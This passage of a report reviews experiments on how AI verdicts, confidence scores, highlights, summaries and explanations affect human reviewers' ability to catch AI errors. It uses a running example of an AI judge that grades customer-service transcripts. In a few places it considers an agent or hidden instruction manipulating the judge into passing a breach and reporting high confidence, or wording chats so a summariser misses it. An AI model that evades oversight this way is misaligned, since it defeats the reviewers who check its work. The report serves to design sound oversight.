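That trade-off may be acceptable for a hospital that mainly faces honest errors, but it is much worse for an organisation that worries about manipulation. At the customer-service company, an agent who has found a way to obtain a "pass" can use it on exactly the transcripts that contain a breach. The AI's good record on other transcripts does not protect the company there, and may make its reviewers more willing to accept the "pass".

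### Boxes and heatmaps

A mark, such as a box around one region, gives the reader something more specific to check than a verdict of "abnormal", which could refer to anything in the image. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps when the AI is wrong.

Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed these verdicts came from real AI systems, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one of these sessions, a box surrounded the suspicious region whenever the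 verdict was "Abnormal". The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file.

The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong verdicts. The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth did not fully believe the cover story.

| Session | Cancers missed (AI verdict "Normal", 4 X-rays) | Healthy patients sent for a scan (AI verdict "Abnormal", 8 X-rays) |
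|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdict only, kept in the file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdict only, deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdict and boxes, kept in the file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

This is better evidence of harm than Dratsch and colleagues' comparison, because the same people also read the same images without the AI. The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers when they worked alone, but a wrong "Normal" from the AI led them to miss the cancers between a fifth and a third of the time. Bernstein and colleagues chose X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly, so that the AI would have room to mislead them.

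The evidence for boxes is weaker. Missed cancers fell from 33.0 to 20.7 percent when the AI used boxes, but none of the four X-rays behind those percentages had a box, because the AI called them normal and boxes appeared only with "Abnormal" verdicts. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images that the AI called normal. Practice could explain the result just as well, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time. The difference also amounts to only two or three decisions out of 20, since five radiologists read the four X-rays in each session.

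On the false alarms, where a box did appear, the error rate fell only from 86.0 to 80.5 percent, which could easily be chance. The boxes did help the radiologists find more cancers when the AI was right.

An online experiment in 2022 compared boxes with another visual aid among 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, looking at the image before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on two of the eight. About half the participants saw the advice with boxes around the important regions. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray.

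When the AI's advice was correct, physicians shown boxes reached the right diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for those shown example images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, with no evidence of a real difference. The experiment had far fewer of these cases, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when it used boxes, whether or not it was right. They didn't rate advice with boxes as clearly more useful, which suggests that designers can't learn much about these effects by asking reviewers which screen they prefer.

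Bernstein and colleagues' results fit with these better than they first appear to. Bernstein and colleagues compared boxes with no boxes, while the online experiment compared boxes with example images and had no group that saw the advice alone. The significant improvement they found was on X-rays that carried no box. The two experiments are most alike in cases where the AI draws attention to a problem that isn't there, and in those cases neither found clear evidence that a box helps the reader reject the false finding.

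Heatmaps gave a more encouraging result in a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested category, then with the category and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30 percent of the suggested categories by one step. When the AI's suggestion came first, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 36.1 percent of cases without heatmaps and 17.8 percent with them.

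Practice may again explain some of the improvement, since the heatmaps came in the last phase. The researchers also altered the categories, while the heatmaps came from the AI model. If the heatmaps remained unaltered, a radiologist could have noticed that a heatmap didn't match its category. If the model itself had been misled, its heatmap would not provide this clue. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

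A highlighted line in a transcript has the same strengths and weaknesses. If the AI judge marks the line where the agent supposedly confirmed the customer's identity, the reviewer can quickly see whether the agent did so. But if the agent had disclosed the account balance ten lines earlier, the highlight draws the reviewer's attention away from the breach. When the verdict is "no breach found", there may be nothing to highlight, and the reviewer has to search the whole transcript without the AI's help.

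### Putting disagreement on record

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists decide differently when they believe the AI's verdict will stay in the patient's file. The radiologists sent 86.0 percent of healthy patients with a false alarm from the AI for a scan when they believed the verdict would be kept, and 80.5 percent when they believed it would be deleted. Missed cancers were also more common when the verdict was kept (33.0 percent versus 26.7 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

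Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there is a record of the disagreement, because agreeing feels safer if someone later sues. The participants knew they were in an experiment and faced no such risk, so the effect may be larger in a hospital. But in the experiment, deleting the verdict removed only a small part of the harm, and the false-alarm rate was still 29 points higher than without the AI.

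Dratsch and Gommers both recommend making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. That advice is compatible with this result, but it depends on what people think they will have to answer for. If a manager at the customer-service company questions reviewers only about the verdicts they overturn, approval becomes the safe choice. The company still needs records to calculate catch rates, but it can keep them for both accepted and overturned verdicts and ask reviewers to justify a sample of each.

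### When people corrected a faulty score

People do sometimes resist a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a computer model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the risk that a child would be placed outside the home was scored 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

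A technical fault then made some scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of information. Most of the displayed scores were still close to what the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers declined to investigate 34 percent of all the reports that the system flagged for mandatory investigation, and 43 percent of those it flagged only because of the fault. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because when social workers visited the families in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too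 low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

The workers used the score, although ignoring it and judging each report on its merits would have produced the same pattern. Before the system arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71 percent. Even so, many of their decisions fitted the correctly calculated score better than the displayed one.

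De-Arteaga and colleagues credit this mainly to the other information workers had. They knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account, and they could open the official records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study can't show which of these mattered most, because it had no comparable group of workers without them. It also counts a score as an error only if it differs from the one the model was meant to produce, so it doesn't show whether workers noticed when the model's intended score was itself wrong about a family.

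The hotline case suggests why access to the source material may protect some reviewers and not others. A radiologist and an AI examine the same image, so an ambiguous shadow that misled the AI may be ambiguous to the radiologist too. The call workers, by contrast, had a phone conversation that the model had never processed. If the customer-service company's AI judge had graded only the transcript, the equivalent would be the log of executed actions or a later complaint from the customer. With such evidence, a reviewer can have reason to doubt the verdict without finding a flaw in the judge's reading.

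### What a score is good for

A score is most useful for deciding which cases a person should read. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was much less accurate when it was least confident, so its confidence was a sensible guide to which cases would benefit from human review. A score used this way only has to rank cases reasonably well, and the reviewer doesn't need to see it.

To use the score to judge an individual verdict, a reviewer also needs to know how often verdicts with that score are right. Pesapane points out that an output of 87 does not mean an 87 percent chance of cancer. The company could test its judge by collecting a few hundred verdicts with scores near 87, having people grade the transcripts without seeing the verdicts, and counting how many verdicts were right. If far fewer than 87 percent were right, reviewers who read the score as a probability will trust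 the judge too much.

Dratsch suggests displaying confidence as a safeguard, but that can help only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence scores. The online experiment with 220 physicians couldn't test this, because its confidence figures were random numbers between 65 and 94 percent. A manipulated AI judge may report confidence as high as one that hasn't been manipulated, because a hidden instruction that gets it to pass a transcript can also get it to report a score of 99.

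For that reason, a reassuring score should never shorten the review of a case chosen for checking. The company should also send reviewers a random sample of high-confidence passes, because a misleading score can otherwise keep a case from reaching a reviewer at all.

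## Showing a summary or explanation written by an AI

Unlike a confidence score, text written by an AI makes claims about the case that a reviewer can check against the transcript. A bad summary deprives the reviewer of evidence because it replaces the source material, while a bad explanation often leaves the evidence available but gives the reviewer a reason not to look at it.

### A summary that hides a breach

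Suppose a customer contacts the company about a failed payment. In line 4 of the transcript, the agent tells the customer that the account is $212 over its limit. In line 7, the agent asks for the membership number and date of birth, and in line 8 the customer gives both correctly. The agent then sets up a payment plan. The policy requires agents to verify a customer's identity before discussing the account, so line 4 is a breach.

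The AI judge passes the transcript, and the reviewer sees this summary: "The customer asked about a failed payment. The agent verified the customer's identity using the membership number and date of birth, explained that the account was over its limit, and set up a payment plan."

Every statement in the summary is true, but it mentions the identity check before the balance, so most readers will assume that the agent did things in that order. Anyone who saw the original lines would spot the breach at once, because the balance is on line 4 and the identity check is on line 7.

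The summary leaves out the order of events. Omissions are hard to notice because they put nothing false on the screen. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of AI summaries of European Parliament debates, distinguishes summaries that omit some speakers from summaries that distort what speakers said. Readers can check a distorted position against the record, but they have no reason to look for a speaker they don't know took part.

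Summaries can also use stronger wording than the source supports. If the agent had asked only for a postcode, "verified the customer's identity" would overstate the check. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* shows the same fault in researchers' own writing, with an example in which a finding that 80 students who used social media more "reported slightly higher anxiety scores" becomes a claim that social media causes anxiety.

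A summary can also change the emphasis, for example by describing the agent's patience at length and the identity check in half a sentence. This matters most when the emphasis varies with who is being described. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, found both race and gender bias in AI summaries of people's life stories. At the company, such a bias could affect which agents' mistakes a reviewer notices.

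An explanation for the same verdict might read, "Pass. The agent asked for two identifiers, and both matched the customer's record." This is also true, but it shows only that the agent did the check, and the breach was that the agent did it at the wrong time. A reviewer who might have opened the transcript to find out why the judge passed the case has less reason to do so, because the explanation already gives an answer.

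### When AI text replaces the source

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured how people decide when they read an AI's answer instead of the sources. In each of five rounds, participants chose between two SUVs for a delivery business, and the right choice had more cargo space relative to its length. One group used an ordinary search engine, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links. In the last round, the model tended to give one vehicle's cargo space with the seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats folded down.

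In the first four rounds, both groups chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The AI group took about 1.6 minutes per round, compared with 3.4 minutes for the search group. In the last round, 93 percent of the search group chose correctly, but only 47 percent of the AI group did.

Of the 51 people in the AI group, 27 received a wrong answer. None of them went back to check it, and all 27 made the wrong choice, so nobody caught the error. The 47 percent who chose correctly were the other 24, who had received accurate information from the AI, in some cases because they had rephrased the question instead of pasting it in. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

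A summariser at the company should make fewer errors than GPT-3.5 did, because current models are far stronger and it would have the transcript, whereas GPT-3.5 answered from memory. But the participants failed because a wrong number looked just like a right one, and a better model doesn't change that. The search group could instead compare several web pages.

Text from an AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always decline. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Access to the AI reduced "I don't know" responses from 44 to 3 percent and correct answers from 27 to 9 percent, according to *AI advice made people three times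 less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026).

The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the AI is usually right. The drop in "I don't know" responses is more relevant to a review screen, because a reviewer who thinks "I can't tell from this" is most likely to open the transcript. Participants gave fewer of these responses even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made participants more willing to say "I don't know", but still much less willing than people without AI.

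### Explanations and rejected proposals

The best field evidence on explanations comes from MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact start-ups and rejects about half of all applications at the first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people to screen 48 real proposals from a health competition, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes for each. Only 72 of the participants were staff, reviewers or other affiliates of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates, although news coverage calls them experienced evaluators.

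GPT-4 assessed each proposal on five criteria and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI advice, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or the verdict with a written rationale. Screeners could read the full proposal in every condition.

The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. The figures for the two kinds of failure come from a regression that Lane and colleagues report.

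| AI's recommendation | No advice | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail, subjective criterion | 24% | about 44% | about 56% |

These figures measure how often people agreed with the AI, not how often they were right. People who saw no advice agreed with the AI 54 percent of the time because they had reached the same decision on their own. Showing them the verdict alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the explanation raised it by only two more.

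The explanation raised agreement by about 12 points on subjective criteria, such as whether a proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. It made no clear difference on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. One plausible reason is that a screener can look for a prototype in the proposal, but can't refute "the quality is too low" by finding a particular line. If so, the company should worry more about explanations for a rubric item such as "the agent showed empathy" than about explanations for the identity check.

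Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI gave a factual reason for rejection and explained it, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI. This fits the idea that a specific reason gives people something to investigate. But the screeners decided how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to confirm their view.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers used quality ratings from outside judges to test whether the extra agreement was a mistake. By that measure, people who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both forms of AI advice beat unaided screening, but that explanations brought no improvement over the verdict alone. Wright (2026), in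 *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a further version in which explanations led to substantially more wrong rejections, meaning rejections of proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

The versions report different results on whether advice with explanations is better than no advice, but none shows it to be better than a verdict alone. A "wrong" recommendation here is one that a few experts disagreed with, and experts can reasonably differ on subjective criteria. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations increase compliance than that they cause errors.

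### Whether the content of an explanation matters

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. None of the versions made people meaningfully more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

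SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses a more dramatic result from Ruth Cohen and colleagues. People caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer, and 37.5 percent when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026, they posted a revision under a new title, in which they reported that the differences among the four forms of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The result is a reason to test explanations before using them, but not strong evidence that showing a probability works better than showing an explanation.

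The mere presence of an explanation may raise confidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with AI models in place of human users and used a placebo text as a control. Explanatory text made the models more confident regardless of its content. In one of the five tasks, the explanation cut their accuracy from 30 to 15 percent. People may react differently, so this is a hypothesis to test on human reviewers.

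Explanations that reveal something objectionable about an AI's reasons do help people overrule it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to make lending decisions with an AI that predicted the risk of default. Participants were more likely to override its recommendation when the explanation revealed that it penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. Explanations can only help in this way if they disclose what actually influenced the AI, and those given by the AI judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested did not.

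Chan also found that participants avoided the explanations when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying. If the company paid reviewers by the number of cases they close, they could have the same incentive to avoid explanations, because finding a reason to doubt the verdict would mean more work.

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less effort than judging the case from scratch. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and participants tended to accept the AI's decision. At the company, "The agent met all verification requirements" saves the reviewer no effort, because checking it means reading the transcript. If the explanation is "The agent completed the identity check in line 8 and first mentioned the account in line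 4", the reviewer can check it in a few seconds and see that the verdict is wrong.

### Highlighting uncertain claims

Another option is to mark the claims most likely to be wrong. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a similar choice between SUVs, this time with answers from GPT-3. For some participants, the software highlighted measurements according to their token probability, the probability the model gave to each number when it generated the text. One group saw red behind measurements with a probability of 50 percent or less and green behind the rest. Another group saw only the red, and a control group saw plain text.

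In the round where the AI's first answer was usually wrong, 26 percent of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent of those who saw both colours. In the earlier rounds, where the AI was usually right, accuracy was high in all three groups. The colours therefore seem to have helped people tell wrong answers from right ones, rather than just making them suspicious of every answer.

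The colours worked by prompting people to check. Among participants who saw the colours and began by asking the AI for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so in the round where it contained errors. Only 2 of 19 comparable participants in the control group ever asked one.

Checking was unusually likely to help in this experiment, however. The researchers had given the model correct measurements for every question except the first one in the last round, so errors were likely to appear in red and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right number. Even so, more than 40 percent of the people who saw colours chose wrongly. Spatharioti and colleagues also warn that token probabilities don't necessarily match the chance that a claim is correct, and that training a model on human preferences can worsen the mismatch.

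Highlighting also can't mark what a summary leaves out, though it suits summaries with many separate facts, such as amounts and dates. Every statement in the summary of the failed-payment case is true, so even a perfect system would leave all of it unmarked. A reviewer who had learned to look for red might then approve the case faster than before.

### When a summary is acceptable

The main argument for summaries is that they save reading time. If a transcript takes five minutes to read, the company's 10,000 transcripts a week would take 833 hours, which is full-time work for about 21 reviewers. About two reviewers could read the summaries instead if each took 30 seconds. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, people with the AI tool worked twice as fast and were just as accurate when its answers were right, which suggests that the savings can be real. A summary can also direct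 a reviewer to the part of a long transcript that matters.

A summary is therefore safest when reviewers use it as a guide to the source material. If they have to decide from the summary alone, the company should at least have a system independent of the judge write it, link each claim to a verbatim passage, and have people regularly check summaries against full transcripts for omissions.

Independence matters partly because AI models tend to favour their own output. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in AI summaries of conversations, used different models to write the summaries and to check them for errors. But one checking model came from the same family as the summariser, and *DIAL-SUMMER* warns that this may have biased its results. The company should also hide the verdict from the summariser, since a model told that the transcript passed may select facts that support a pass.

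A separate summariser still doesn't provide a fully independent second opinion. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found decisions can get worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. If the judge and the summariser both misread line 4, their agreement adds no evidence, but it may reassure a reviewer.

Links to verbatim passages make false claims easier to catch. The software should copy each passage directly from the transcript, because an AI that retypes a quotation can change it. But links would not have exposed the breach in the failed-payment case. The claim that the agent verified the customer's identity would link to lines 7 and 8, which support it completely.

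For that rule, the company should ask the summariser to identify the first line that reveals anything about the account and the line that completes the identity check. Here they are lines 4 and 8, so the disclosure came before the check was complete, which breaks the rule. If the summariser overlooked line 4 and gave a later line as the first disclosure, the reviewer could still find the error by reading only the first eight lines. A summary built around the policy's rules narrows the reviewer's search in a way that a general account of the conversation does not.

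The only way to find out how often summaries leave out something important is to compare them with the full source. The rate depends on the model, the length of the transcripts and the policy, so the company has to measure its own. A person should read the whole transcript and note any breaches before seeing the summary, because someone who reads the summary first may overlook whatever it omits. This work is slow, and *DIAL-SUMMER* covers only 192 pairs of conversations and summaries because annotating them took so much effort.

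The sample also has to contain enough breaches. Suppose the company wants to be 95 percent confident that its summaries hide fewer than one breach in ten. If they hid exactly one in ten, the chance that they revealed all n breaches in a sample would be 0.9^n, which first falls below 5 percent when n is 29. The company therefore needs a sample with about 29 breaches, and the summaries must reveal all of them. If 5 percent of transcripts contain a breach, finding 29 means reading about 580 transcripts in full, which takes roughly 48 hours at five minutes each.

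Such a sample measures ordinary errors much better than manipulation. Suppose one agent has learned to word chats so that the summariser misses a breach, and it does this in five of the week's 10,000 transcripts. A random sample of 580 has about a 74 percent chance of including none of those five.

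## Explanations, excerpts and full documents compared in the same experiments

Instead of a summary, an organisation can show reviewers excerpts or the whole source, with or without an explanation. Three experiments compared several of these displays by having separate groups of people do the same task.

Si, Goyal and colleagues ran the earliest of the three studies, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them deceptive. One group of 16 workers saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia by a search system. A third saw the claims with a short explanation in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged whether each claim was true, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

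People who saw only the claims were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who saw the paragraphs and 74 percent for those who saw the explanation. The explanation also cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1.0, so it looked better on average.

But ChatGPT was wrong about 22 percent of the claims. On those, people who read its explanation were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who read the paragraphs and 49 percent for people who had no help. Showing the paragraphs next to the explanation didn't clearly solve the problem. People who saw both were right on 43 percent of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and they took slightly longer than people who saw only the paragraphs.

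A fifth group read two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. They judged 56 percent of claims correctly where the single explanation was wrong, but only 73 percent where it was right, compared with 87 percent for people who saw the single explanation. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but the experiment still shows how people respond to the mistakes that remain.

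### Ten ways to show an AI fact-checker's work

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment. Their 1,918 cases were single sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the correct labels.

The AI judge was a fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote its reasoning about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

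Online workers who did their own research were right on 75.1 percent of the sentences, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI, but they did better than the AI where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and sent the other 280 sentences to people. With several people voting on each sentence, this raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

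The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, only about 111 of which were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed.

To find the best display for the uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no assistance. Another saw an evidence-only display, with the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. The rest saw other combinations of the AI's output, including one group that saw two opposing cases.

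The evidence-only display raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, and no other display improved it significantly. When the AI's verdict was right, people with the evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent without assistance. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent without assistance, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

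Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised people's accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than without assistance. Jain and colleagues put this group's overall accuracy at 69.8 percent, which implies that it was right on only about 45 percent of the cases the AI got wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance.

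The participants had been warned repeatedly that the AI could be wrong. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for high accuracy, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Such reminders and incentives are therefore weak protection against over-reliance on persuasive AI output.

The evidence-only display probably succeeded in part because people who don't know the AI's verdict can't defer to it. The AI can also find the right web page but misread it, and its quotation may still help a person reach the correct answer. The AI's selection of quotations mattered too, since people who saw only the search results did no better than people without assistance.

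People took longer with every form of assistance, including the evidence, than with none, perhaps because they read the extra text and followed links to the original pages.

### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence-only display. Several people voted on each of the 280 sentences, and the majority was right 84.5 percent of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3 percent, higher than the AI alone or the AI with unassisted people.

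Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

Practice can matter a lot. In a later round, unassisted people were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent, and on 74.1 percent of the 280 uncertain ones. On those uncertain sentences, the evidence-only display no longer made a significant difference, but the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent.

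The combined system reached 90.3 percent with practised people working unassisted and 90.5 percent with those who saw the evidence. A company whose reviewers check verdicts every day should therefore not expect the gain that Jain and colleagues found among less experienced people. The full display is a more serious concern because it made practised people perform worse.

### The same facts with a document, excerpts or an explanation

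Jain and colleagues' participants could search the whole web, so no group had a fixed document that contained the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested a task closer to checking a transcript. They asked 162 members of the public in the United States to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers, including the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding.

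The AI's real answers were all accurate. The researchers therefore had the AI write plausible wrong ones, for example by moving a Scottish study to Alberta, and made 30 percent of the answers wrong on average. Each participant could open one kind of supporting information:

- The first group of 54 people could read and search the full article.
- The second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the AI's answer and the name of the field.
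- The third saw an explanation from an AI model that had read the article and had instructions to justify the answer.

The second and third groups couldn't open the article. The table gives the published averages.

| Display | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
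| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in acceptance are far too large for that. Since 70 percent of the answers were correct, a perfect reviewer would accept 70 percent. People with the explanation accepted far too many, and people with the paragraphs accepted slightly too few.

The three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, so asking reviewers how sure they felt would not have revealed the problem. The explanation group trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, but did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

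### Catch rates from accuracy and acceptance

The published averages are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. Let b be the catch rate and a the share of correct answers that people accepted. With 70 percent of the answers correct,

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3b

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2b − 1)

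For the full article, the difference is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, so b is about 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the paragraphs and 0.41 for the explanation. People who read the explanation therefore missed about six in ten wrong answers, even though their overall accuracy was only five points below that of people with the article.

Substituting b into the first equation gives a, and 1 − a is the false rejection rate. From these two rates we can calculate d′, which measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, and c, which measures how reluctant they are to reject. The next table lists d′ and c for all three experiments. Where people were not shown the AI's verdict, "catching" an error means reaching the opposite conclusion from the AI.

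| Experiment | Display | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 49% | 39% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Si and colleagues | Retrieved paragraphs | 54% | 21% | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Si and colleagues | Paragraphs and explanation | 43% | 13% | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Jain and colleagues | No assistance | 62% | 29% | 0.9 | 0.14 |
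| Jain and colleagues | Evidence only | 64% | 21% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | about 45% | 14% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues | Explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

The d′ and c values, and the catch and false rejection rates for Irons and colleagues, are calculated from group averages. The researchers did not report them. Averages hide differences between people, and the figures are too rough to support conclusions from small gaps in d′. For instance, the 2 percent false rejection rate is based on about 11 decisions. However, Irons and colleagues found in their own statistical test that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than the other groups.

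In all three experiments, people who saw an AI's explanation were about as good at telling right from wrong as people who saw only excerpts, but they were much less willing to reject. If the explanation group in Irons and colleagues' experiment had kept its d′ of 1.8 but been as willing to reject answers as the group with the full article, it would have caught about 71 percent of the wrong answers instead of 41 percent.

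Jain and colleagues' warnings and bonus did not prevent over-reliance, so keeping the explanation and telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not be enough. The explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment were also unusually honest. The model was told to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. A manipulated judge would probably be less helpful, and reviewers' d′ would then fall as well.

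At the customer-service company, 100 of the week's 10,000 verdicts are wrong. If its reviewers performed at the rates in the table, they would catch about 41 of these errors with explanations, while overturning 191 right verdicts. With excerpts they would catch 81 but overturn 1,570 right verdicts, and with full transcripts they would catch 74 and overturn 905. The real numbers would differ, partly because people who rarely see an error may become less willing to reject a verdict. The company has to decide how many false rejections it is willing to correct for each extra error it catches.

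Most participants in these comparisons were lay people, and professional reviewers may read more carefully. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the supporting information, so their results describe people who looked at it, and a reviewer who never opens the transcript will do worse.

None of the three experiments included an adversary, so nobody tried to corrupt the explanation, hide the relevant passage or choose misleading excerpts. In the first two, the AI made unintentional mistakes, and in the third, the researchers planted the errors.

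### When people can check an explanation

An explanation should do the most harm when the reviewer cannot check it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 high-school graduates. The participants judged AI answers to problems that few of them could solve, taken from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

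Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61 percent of the correct ones and rejected 47 percent of the wrong ones (calculated from the published accuracy). When the AI also argued that its answer was correct, they accepted 75 percent of the correct answers but rejected only 42 percent of the wrong ones. When they saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68 percent of the correct answers and rejected 53 percent of the wrong ones.

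Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell whether the AI was right. This is open to doubt, because people who saw the AI's full reasoning trace had the same overall accuracy (60.4 percent) as those who saw the two-sided arguments. Each group had only 25 people, and every group did little better than guessing.

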